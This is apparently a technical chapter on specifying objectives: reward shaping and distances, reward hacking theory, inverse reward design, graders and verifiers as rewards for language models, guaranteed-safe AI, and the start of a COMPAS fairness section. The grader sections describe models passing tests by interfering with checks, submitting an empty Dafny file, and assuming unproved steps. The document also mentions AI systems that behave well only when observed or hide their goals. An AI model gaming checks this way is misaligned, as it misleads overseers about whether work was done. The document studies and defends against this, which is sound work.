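If the designer had added 9 points for reaching the pile but left out the deductions, the robot that walks back and forth would collect about 47 points, and the one that delivers the rubbish only 27. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any addition that does not come from a potential may make a worse policy score best. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect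 on learning as using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates of how good each state is, so they guide the learner without changing the task.

If the environment's rules are known, rewards can also be redistributed among an action's possible results without changing how policies rank, as long as the average reward stays the same. For example, if an action has two equally likely results, rewards of 10 and 0 have the same average as a reward of 5 for each. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on the theorem that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and this kind of redistribution turns one into the other.

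### Distances between reward functions

Two reward functions written by different people will almost never match exactly, so it is useful to measure how far apart they are. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because multiplying a reward function by 100 can change its values greatly without changing how it ranks policies, and negating a function with tiny values reverses the ranking while barely changing the values.

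Comparing two reward functions by training a policy on each takes a lot of computation and can be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B to C and a reward function that ranks A first, C second and B last. A system trained on either ranking chooses A. If A later becomes unavailable, the system trained on the reward function chooses C, the user's last choice.

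Their alternative, called EPIC, compares the reward functions directly:

1. Choose a sample of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Convert each reward function to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

3. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over the sample. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

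In the second step, $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random, and the expectation is the average over these draws. If a potential raises the reward for arriving at a state, it lowers the reward for leaving that state by a matching amount, so the added terms cancel the potential's effect. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

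Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where a point has to get round a wall to a goal. They compared the true reward with four learned ones and with "Mirage", a reward they wrote to make the method fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | True return after training |
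|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Learned rewards with small distances produced good policies, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. But when the transitions came from random moves, Mirage had a smaller distance than any learned reward, even though the policy trained on it was about as bad as the worst of theirs. This happened because random moves seldom reached the far spot. When an expert's moves were added, the point got round the wall often enough to expose the fault. With the expert's moves alone, Mirage's distance was only 0.00005, because an expert has no reason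 to go to the far spot. The method can therefore find a fault only if the sample includes the place where the reward is wrong.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small enough distance guarantees a good policy, but the guarantee is weak, so their experiments are better evidence for EPIC. The loss is at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance, where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of a reward and $K$ measures how badly the sample under-represents what the best policies do. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions, $K$ can be as high as 2,500 even when the sample is uniform. With $K$ that high, rewards of about 1 point and $\gamma$ at 0.99, the bound rules out no possible loss unless the distance is below about 0.00005.

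EPIC also scores transitions that cannot happen. In the corridor example, its random draws would include a jump from the dock straight to the bin, and the distance would depend on whatever the code returned for that jump. Gleave and colleagues included such transitions deliberately, since a step that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward gives inaccurate values so far from its training data, and its method takes the environment's rules into account. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of samples that contain few of the possible transitions.

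STARC corrects two further faults in EPIC. EPIC can report a positive distance between rewards that rank all policies the same way, because it does not account for the averaging described above. It also measures losses against the size of the individual rewards, when it should measure them against the gap between the best and worst policies. If that gap is 1 point, a loss of 0.9 points is nearly as bad as possible, however large the individual rewards are.

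A STARC distance removes both shaping and averaging, for example by subtracting the value of each state under a fixed policy such as moving at random. It then rescales both reward functions to the same size and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that the result is 0 exactly when the rankings are identical. They also proved that there are positive constants $L$ and $U$, for a given environment, with

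$$L\,d(R_1,R_2)\;\le\;\max_{J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)}\frac{J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)}\;\le\;U\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

The middle expression is the largest loss, measured by $R_1$, from switching to a policy that scores at least as high under $R_2$, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies under $R_1$. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with this property is within constant factors of STARC, so little improvement is possible in theory.

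In practice, STARC was moderately better than EPIC. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. In a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate the distance from samples, STARC put four altered rewards in the expected order. But the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 when it should have been 0, so someone relying on that number alone would have wrongly rejected the copy.

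Outside benchmarks, there is seldom a true reward function to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions produced by different methods or from different data, and trusting larger clusters of similar functions more. Reward functions written by separate teams of engineers could be compared in the same way, though this would not catch an omission that all the teams made.

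### One wrong outcome in a thousand

A designer might use a weaker test than identical rankings, requiring only that the written reward never reverse the owner's order. The reward that gave credit for cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen passed this test. However, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that reward functions almost never pass once policies can choose actions at random. Over all such policies, two reward functions pass only if they rank policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

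In the kitchen example, the written reward gives 0.5 points to a robot that cleans the attic on half its runs and nothing on the rest, and 0 points to one that always cleans only the kitchen. To the owner they are worth 0.5 and 1, so the written reward ranks the two robots in the opposite order from the owner.

If two reward functions never conflict and neither is constant, they must rank all policies the same way. The argument assumes that a robot may toss a weighted coin at the start of a run to choose which policy to follow throughout. The two reward functions share a best policy and a worst one, and by tossing a coin between those two a robot can reach any score in between. For any other policy, one coin weighting matches its score on the first reward function and one matches its score on the second. If the weightings differ, a coin weighted halfway between them scores higher than the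 policy on one reward function and lower on the other, which is a conflict. The weightings must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rankings are the same. Skalse and colleagues extended the result to policies that choose afresh at every step, and showed that it still holds among policies that are close to the best or nearly deterministic.

A single error in a reward function can do a lot of damage. Suppose a system picks one of 1,000 outcomes. The first is worth 0.001 points to the owner, the second 0.002, and so on up to the 999th, which is worth 0.999. The last is worth nothing. The code scores the first 999 correctly but assigns 2 points to the last. Its average error is only 0.002 points, and its correlation with the owner's values is 0.98. But the policy with the highest return under this code always picks the last outcome, so the owner gets nothing.

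Low average error on test data is therefore weak evidence. If an outcome makes up a share $p$ of the data, an average error of $\delta$ allows an error as large as $\delta/p$ on that outcome, and training can then make the rare outcome common. A small enough average error rules out a large loss. With 1,000 equally common outcomes, the owner can lose at most 1,000 times the average error, so guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 points requires an average error below 0.0001. With a million outcomes, it requires an average error below 0.0000001.

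Learned rewards do fail in this way. In the maze experiment, the policies trained alongside the two rewards learned from demonstrations had good true returns of −5.43 and −5.05. New policies trained on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7, presumably because they tried things the first policies never had. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found such "relearning" failures in other simulated tasks.

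The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every conflict, however small. If the code scored the last outcome only 0.0005 points too high, it would still rank all 1,000 outcomes correctly. It would conflict with the owner's ranking of some policies that mix outcomes by chance, but in one such conflict the owner loses only 0.0001 points. The definition also counts behaviour that the owner would love but the code would score badly, even if the robot is very unlikely to learn it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they concede that the definition is arguably too strict.

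*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the strict definition "clearly too restrictive". It proposes that reward hacking occurs only when the written reward correlates with the true one on the behaviour of some reference policy, but training on the written reward produces a policy worse than the reference. This is closer to what engineers worry about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the strict definition but applies it to only two policies: a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the repaired reward. It proves that the repaired reward does not conflict with the true one over these two. This guarantee is much weaker than agreement over all policies, but it covers the policy that someone is about to use.

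### Value alignment verification

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a "driver's test", a short list of questions that any robot could take. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colours of the cells a robot visits, and that the human and the robot use the same features. They also assumed that the robot always acts to maximise its own reward.

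Suppose the robot's weights are $w'$ and it says which of two trajectories it prefers. If $\Phi(\xi)$ is the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory $\xi$, preferring $\xi_B$ to $\xi_A$ means that

$$w'\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_B)-\Phi(\xi_A)\big) > 0.$$

Each right answer rules out some of the possible weights. A test is complete when every remaining set of weights leads only to policies that the human also considers best. Many questions are redundant, and a standard optimisation method removes them.

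In one of their grid worlds, a green cell is worth 50 points, each white cell −1, and each blue cell, which stands for water, −50. Two questions are enough to test a robot there. One checks that the robot would rather finish at the green cell than visit more white ones, and the other that it would rather cross white cells than blue ones. Any robot that meets the assumptions and answers both correctly will behave as well as possible on that map.

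The test is short because its writer already knows the human's weights. If the human can only say which trajectories look better, the questions have to come from those judgements. In a driving simulator with a simulated human, one test with six questions chosen from 100 comparisons classified every reward function correctly. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 percent.

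Brown and colleagues also proved that a tester can use two questions to check a robot across infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it. If the tester can only watch which action the robot takes in each state, no test can establish that the robot is exactly aligned, because it might act differently the next time.

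The assumptions suit hand-written rewards quite well, since these are usually weighted sums and anyone can read the weights in the code. The weak point is that the shared list of features may be incomplete. If it omits passenger comfort, a car can pass every question and still give its passengers an uncomfortable ride. When a robot answers questions about itself, its answers must also reflect the reward it actually acts on. An AI that behaves well only when observed would violate that assumption.

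### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), addresses the features a designer forgot. It proposes that a robot should infer what the designer probably wanted, given that the designer wrote the reward function with particular environments in mind, rather than take the function literally.

They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If $\tilde w$ are the written weights, $w^*$ the intended ones and $\tilde M$ the training environment, then

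$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,w^*\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

The expectation is the true return of a robot trained on the written weights, where $\phi(\xi)$ gives the features of its trajectory $\xi$. $\beta$ sets how competent the designer is assumed to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of intended weights.

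Suppose the designer tested the robot on dirt and grass and never thought of lava. An intended reward with no penalty for lava and one with a penalty of 10 would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward is no evidence for one over the other. The robot then comes to a lava field where a short cut would gain it 4 points if lava has no penalty and lose it 6 if the penalty is 10. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward goes around the lava.

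Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps whose terrain was 5 percent lava. Robots that reasoned this way entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the code had no feature for lava and the robots had only raw sensor readings. Every method did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

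The method doesn't distinguish unfamiliar dangers from unfamiliar benefits, so a cautious robot will also avoid a pot of gold. It also needs the intended reward to be among the possibilities the robot considers, and the designer to be reasonably good at writing rewards. The mistakes that Booth and colleagues saw in a very small game suggest that $\beta$ should not be set very high. They also followed a pattern, whereas the formula treats errors as random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list biased errors as a problem for later work.

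Two papers get more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) asks for a separate reward function for each training environment and combines them, assuming that the designer's errors are independent across environments. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer compare candidate reward functions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the written reward as an uncertain approximation of the intended one, on the grounds that the intended one is too complex to write down exactly.

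### Tasks that no ordinary reward function expresses

All of these methods assume that some reward function captures the intended objective, even if nobody can write it down. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that this assumption can be false for Markov rewards, the usual kind, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

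Imagine a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms and can switch the light on or off in each. The owner wants exactly one light on, so two policies are acceptable: on in the first room and off in the second, or the reverse. The state records only which room the robot is in. For both policies to have the highest return, "on" and "off" must be equally good in each room. But then leaving both lights on or both off is just as good, so no reward function can give the highest return to only the two acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues give the similar example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

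Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that takes a small environment and a task, and either returns a reward function that expresses the task or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly every condition they tried, no reward function could express some of the sets. Random sets may not resemble what people want, so this does not show how often real tasks are inexpressible.

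*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) responds to these counterexamples by starting with preferences between whole sequences of states and actions, then deriving preferences between policies from them. An engineer would probably solve the lights problem by giving the robot a memory. If the state also records what the robot did in the last room, the reward can be 1 point for doing the opposite. *Reward machines*, small state machines that track what has happened so far, provide this kind of memory systematically. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a ranking of the "exactly one" kind can be expressed by reward machines and by temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot eventually reaches A". But temporal logic cannot express some rankings that an ordinary reward function can, so replacing rewards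 with logical rules would let us express some new tasks but no longer express some others.

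## Unit tests and proof checkers used as reward functions

Language models learn mathematics and programming largely from graders, the programs that mark each answer and supply its reward. Graders reject some correct work and accept some wrong work, and both mistakes affect training. This happens even though grading looks easier than scoring a drive, since a sum has one right answer and code either passes its tests or fails them. A proof checker covers every possible input, which tests cannot do, but someone still has to specify what the program should do.

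### How a grader trains a language model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which helped make this kind of training standard, describes a first model, R1-Zero, whose reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that simple code could compare it with the known answer. For programming, the grader ran test cases from competitions, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The format reward gave the model credit for putting its reasoning between two markers.

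DeepSeek decided against training a second neural network to judge answers to reasoning tasks because it had found that such networks are open to reward hacking in large training runs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the added complexity of training such a network as a further reason. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, which simple code cannot check (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024).

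The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization*, compares several answers to the same question. The model writes a group of $K$ answers, the grader gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$, called the advantage, more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

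Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem, and the grader gives 3.5 points for a pass and 0.5 for code that runs but fails. Each passing answer has an advantage of 3.75 if only one passes, 1.68 if four pass, and 0.56 if twelve pass. If all 16 pass, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. A wrongly accepted answer therefore does the most damage on a hard problem, where few other answers pass. If the grader wrongly rejects a correct answer, training makes that answer less likely whenever another answer in its group passes.

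### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used from 2024 to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code but not the tests. To pass, its change must satisfy tests that failed before the original programmers' fix and not break tests that already passed.

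To make these tests fair, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and kept the 500 that passed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4 percent of the 138 had faulty tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very capable programmer.

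Of the 138 problems, 35.5 percent had tests that were too narrow, requiring details of the original fix that were not in the description. The tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name, or doesn't need a separate function, fails before any test of the behaviour runs. Another 18.8 percent had tests that were too wide and checked for extra features. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two.

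The 59.4 percent error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a model had found hard. It comes to about 82 faulty problems, or at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI judged nearly impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. A test that is too narrow therefore favours a model that has memorised the original fix over a model that works out a different but equally good fix. OpenAI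 stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

### Tests that accept wrong work

When a grader accepts wrong answers, the reward keeps rising and training appears to be going well. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Developers often have a stricter check, such as a fuller set of tests, but running it on every answer can take too much compute, so they have to decide which answers to audit.

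*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of making that choice. In the main experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters practised on programming problems from the website LeetCode, writing 16 answers to each of 16 problems per training step. The weak grader had a gap that let an answer pass by interfering with the check, while the strict grader always ran the problem's real tests. The researchers ran the strict grader on every answer for measurement, but let only the audited results affect training.

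Each run started from a model that had already trained for 80 steps without audits, and continued for 40 more. At the start of the runs, 24 percent of the model's answers passed the weak grader without solving the problem. In the runs with audits, the strict grader checked up to a third of the answers that passed, and any wrong answer it caught received −2.5 points instead of 3.5.

| Which passing answers the strict grader checked | Wrong answers that passed the weak grader, last ten steps |
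|---|---|
| None | 53% of all answers |
| Single answers chosen at random | 46–56% |
| All passes in randomly chosen groups | 36–52% |
| All passes in the groups with the fewest passes | Close to 0% |

The last method removed the cheating within about ten steps in all three of its runs. It also needed about half as many audits as the random methods, because the audit budget was a share of the passes, which became fewer as the cheating disappeared.

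The advantages explain most of this. A wrong answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one in its group to pass, but 0.56 if it is one of twelve, so catching it in the first case prevents much stronger reinforcement of cheating. Groups with few passes also contained proportionally more cheating. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 percent of audits in those groups found a wrong answer, compared with 44 to 46 percent in random groups.

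The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of answers. In a group with four wrong answers that pass and twelve that fail, each of the four has an advantage of +1.68 without an audit. If the strict grader catches all four and gives them 0.5, the score for an ordinary failure, all 16 answers have the same reward and every advantage is 0. Training on that group then does nothing to discourage cheating, and unaudited groups still encourage it. A score of −2.5 gives each of the four an advantage of −1.68 instead, because it is as far below 0.5 as the passing score of 3.5 is above it.

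Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. Cheating still reached 46 percent when they scored caught answers as ordinary failures, but fell to 0.04 percent when they scored them −2.5. Scoring caught answers as ordinary failures was unreliable even when the strict grader checked every pass. In three such runs, 21, 1 and 8 percent of answers near the end still involved cheating.

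Auditing random groups can also reduce cheating if the effect of each audit is scaled up to make up for the groups skipped. Li and colleagues tested this correction on the LeetCode problems, where it brought cheating below 2 percent in two runs and to 3.4 percent in a third. It also reduced cheating in a second experiment, with arithmetic puzzles and a slightly smaller model, but the models solved 8 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than those whose audits had started with the groups with the fewest passes.

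On the LeetCode problems, the share of correct answers was about the same whether or not the audits had stopped the cheating. Cheating had mostly replaced wrong answers that failed with wrong answers that passed. A developer who tracked only the number of problems really solved would not have noticed it.

Before training, the researchers sampled answers from the starting model and added up the advantages that wrong but passing answers would receive under each audit method. If the total was negative, they predicted that cheating would die out. The predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs.

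The models were small, the runs were short, and the cheating had already started. The strict grader was also reliable, and Li and colleagues warn that training would push a model towards any blind spots in the grader. The method worked with a budget of a fifth of the passes but failed with a tenth, with cheating at 40 and 45 percent in two runs.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) trains a model to write small user interfaces, scores them with another language model, and uses audits to correct that grader. An auditing program compares the grader's scores with whether simulated users could complete their tasks, looking for failures that scored high and successes that scored low. It then revises the scoring rules and tests them on stored examples before accepting the change. The audit can find both kinds of error if there is a trustworthy record of which tasks succeeded.

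### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In Dafny, the language with built-in proof checking, a programmer writes a specification next to the code. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a program that looks for the number `x` in a list. A slightly simplified version of its specification is:

```dafny
method Find(list: seq<int>, x: int) returns (pos: int)
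  ensures 0 <= pos <= |list|
  ensures pos < |list| ==> list[pos] == x
  ensures x !in list[..pos]
```

Positions in the list start at 0. The first `ensures` line requires the result `pos` to be either a position in the list or the list's length, written `|list|`. The next requires that if `pos` is a position, `x` is there. The last requires that `x` does not occur anywhere before `pos`. So the program must return the first position of `x`, or the length of the list if `x` is missing.

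The verifier turns the code and specification into logical statements called *proof obligations*, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. The solver usually needs hints, such as a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. Here the key invariant is that `x` is not among the numbers checked so far. If the solver proves every obligation, the program meets its specification for every list and every `x`, including lists no tester would have thought of.

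The guarantee assumes that the verifier itself works, and it covers only what the specification mentions. If the author forgets the last line, a program that always returns the length of the list will pass, because the length is an allowed result and the middle line applies only to results smaller than the length. The verifier would be right to accept this useless program, since it satisfies the remaining two lines. Provers such as Lean, in which people or models build up the proof step by step, have the same limitation.

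### Training a model against a verifier

Ma and colleagues used a verifier as the reward function for language models that write Dafny code. The model gets a specification that it must not change, and it writes the program and the hints. It can submit several times, reading the verifier's error messages in between, and the best submission counts.

A reward for complete proofs alone would teach little, because a beginner almost never finishes one. The researchers therefore score a submission by $\Omega$, the weighted share of the required obligations that it proves, which runs from 0 to 1. They fix the list of obligations in advance so that a model cannot raise its score by setting itself easier ones. A complete proof earns 2 extra points. Changing the specification costs 1 point and the bonus, and telling the verifier to accept a step without proof costs another 3. The possible scores are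 then:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof with a step taken on trust | −2 or lower |

A separate program audits every submission. It extracts the submission's specification and compares it with the original, ignoring changes to layout or names, and searches for instructions that allow unproved steps.

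In one task, the model had to complete the proof for a program that removes odd numbers from a list. On its third attempt, it submitted an essentially empty file, which the verifier passed because there was nothing to prove. The audit detected the missing specification, and the submission scored −0.6. On its fourth attempt, the model restored the original program, added a hint and completed the proof, earning the full 3 points.

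Another case exposed an impossible specification, a fault the audit was not designed to detect. The specification asked for a program that takes any whole numbers $x$ and $y$ more than 2 apart and returns a whole number $z$ with $x < z^2 < y$. For 4 and 8 no such number exists, because none of 5, 6 and 7 is a square. The model worked this out, then had the verifier assume the missing step without proof. The verifier reported success, and the audit gave the submission −3. That was the right score for cheating, but no program could have met the specification. The same file also required a second program to prove that 1 equals 2. Dafny will accept this if it assumes that the first program meets its specification, because anything follows from a contradiction.

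After training, the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, produced verified programs for 93.5 percent of new Dafny tasks, up from 66 percent. When the reward was instead 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else, the model reached only 71 percent.

Ma and colleagues also tried a harder task based on SWE-bench Verified. The model had to fix a bug in a real project and separately write a small verified program describing the correct behaviour. After training, 88.1 percent of the small programs passed verification, but only 72.5 percent of the fixes passed the project's tests. The verifier never checked the fixes, so the small program could pass even when the fix was wrong. However, some of the failed fixes may have been correct, because the tests came from SWE-bench and OpenAI had found that its tests reject correct work.

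### Checking the specification itself

The audit compares a specification with the original, so it does not show whether the original was right. Another of Ma and colleagues' tools, called *hidden probes*, does not show this either. The researchers keep the hints from a known proof secret and check whether the model's own hints are strong enough to establish the same facts. In `Find`, one probe would check that `x` is not among the numbers examined so far. This tests the quality of the proof, so a good proof of a bad specification would pass.

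Even these probes needed careful design. When the researchers inserted the secret hints as extra loop invariants, programs with worthless hints passed most of the probes, because a verifier may assume an invariant while proving that it continues to hold. When they inserted each secret hint as a separate statement to prove, the pass rate fell to about a third of what it had been. They also dropped roughly two thirds of the known hints because these were provable without help.

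A programmer can test the specification itself by writing deliberately broken programs and checking that the specification rejects them. When `Find` searches the list 3, 7, 7 for 7, the full specification accepts only position 1. Without its last line, the specification also accepts position 2, where the second 7 is, and 3, the length of the list. A broken program that always returns the length would therefore pass, which shows that the specification is missing something. A program that returns the last 7 would also pass, but that is a fault only if the author cares which 7 it finds.

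Checking that the specification accepts at least one program known to be good is just as useful. The impossible task about squares would have failed this test immediately. As with graders, one check looks for wrong work that the specification accepts and the other for correct work that it rejects. Both cover only the mistakes that someone thinks to try.

It can also help to translate the formal text back into ordinary language and ask the person who wanted the program whether it is right. Without its last line, the specification for `Find` translates to: "The result is a position in the list or the length of the list. If it is a position, the number is there." Someone who wanted the first 7 can see that the word "first" is missing, and that the program isn't required to find a 7 at all. The human or language model doing the translation should not see the original request, or they may repeat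 the request instead of translating the formal text.

This is easier for a three-line specification than for a real project. In Ma and colleagues' data, the median specification is 16 lines long for the Dafny programs and 117 for the SWE-bench tasks. A faithful translation of 117 lines is long, and a reader has to notice what it leaves out.

Language models increasingly write specifications too, which makes these checks more important. Ma and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found weakened specifications among those written by models. The audit by Ma and colleagues would not help in such cases, because it needs a trusted original specification.

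### Proving that an AI system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed applying the same idea to AI systems that act in the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Such a proof could cover situations that no test had included, and people could rely on it without trusting the AI system.

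The obvious objection is that the safety specification is the weak part. Dafny's verifier accepted an empty file because it had been given nothing to check, and a proof about an AI system would likewise not cover anything its specification left out. A missing line in `Find` is easy to add once someone notices it, but a specification of acceptable effects on the world would have to cover far more cases, and a capable system would have more ways to satisfy it without doing what was intended.

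Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept much of this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, although Bengio also co-wrote the 2024 proposal. They write that it seems impossible to state formally the difference between morally right and wrong behaviour without listing every possible case. They compare the problem to drafting laws, where people with enough at stake find ways to obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. An AI system with a lot of computing power could similarly exploit a small ambiguity in its safety instructions.

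The objection is weaker against narrow specifications. "The pump never delivers more than 5 millilitres an hour" is useful to prove, and its meaning is fairly clear if the sensor works. The difficulty grows as the specification moves from physical limits towards words such as "acceptable", and people would most like that broader kind of guarantee for general AI systems.

Bengio and colleagues' answer is to stop relying on a single reading of the specification. They propose a separate AI system, trained to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own, that checks another system's proposed actions in three steps:

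1. It generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, which can be in ordinary language.
2. It estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a set threshold, it blocks the action.

Suppose the rule is "do not delete anyone's work", and an AI assistant proposes clearing out old drafts. The checking system assigns an 80 percent probability to "work" meaning finished documents, in which case the chance of a violation is 1 percent. It assigns the other 20 percent to "work" meaning anything a person wrote, in which case the chance is 95 percent. The weighted average risk is about 20 percent, so a system with a 30 percent threshold would allow the deletion. Bengio and colleagues' rule blocks it because the chance of violating at least one reading is at least 95 percent. The assistant could ask first or choose an action that is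 safe on both readings.

This makes a badly worded rule much less dangerous, because an omission in one reading does no harm if another plausible reading covers it. It also makes the system cautious. If each of 20 readings has an independent 2 percent chance of being violated, the chance of violating at least one is 33 percent, so a strict threshold could block a lot of ordinary work. The robots that planned for the worst plausible reward had the same problem.

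The specification problem also remains. The checking system has to include the right reading among the plausible ones. If none of its readings of "work" covers a half-finished spreadsheet, it won't protect the spreadsheet. Developers also have to decide how plausible a reading must be to count, and that threshold sets an acceptable level of risk, as the crash penalty does in a car's reward function.

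Contradictions cause trouble here, as they did in Dafny. The checking system works with conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of two things happening together divided by the chance of the one that is assumed. If a question assumes something impossible, this becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer is equally valid. Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject questions whose assumptions are impossible, and possibly those whose assumptions are extremely unlikely.

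The checking system that Bengio and colleagues propose gives up the main attraction of a proof, because it produces an estimate that could be wrong, whereas a verifier either proves a statement or doesn't. They say the system would have to be at least as capable as the AI system it checks. In the short term, they suggest adapting existing language models for the job, which they admit would not be perfectly reliable. The paper is a research plan and reports no trials of the method. They also leave open whether the checks would hold against an AI system that hides its goals.

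## Fairness written as a formula

Researchers have written more than twenty definitions of "fair" as formulas, and have proved that some of the most natural ones cannot all hold at once except in special cases. The proofs came out of a dispute about software that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend.

### The COMPAS dispute

The software, called COMPAS, gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores and compared them with what the defendants did in the two years after they were scored. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as higher risk and a new arrest as reoffending.

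| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones, and among people who did, it had missed white defendants far more often. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that a flag meant much the same for both groups because about six in ten flagged defendants in each group reoffended.

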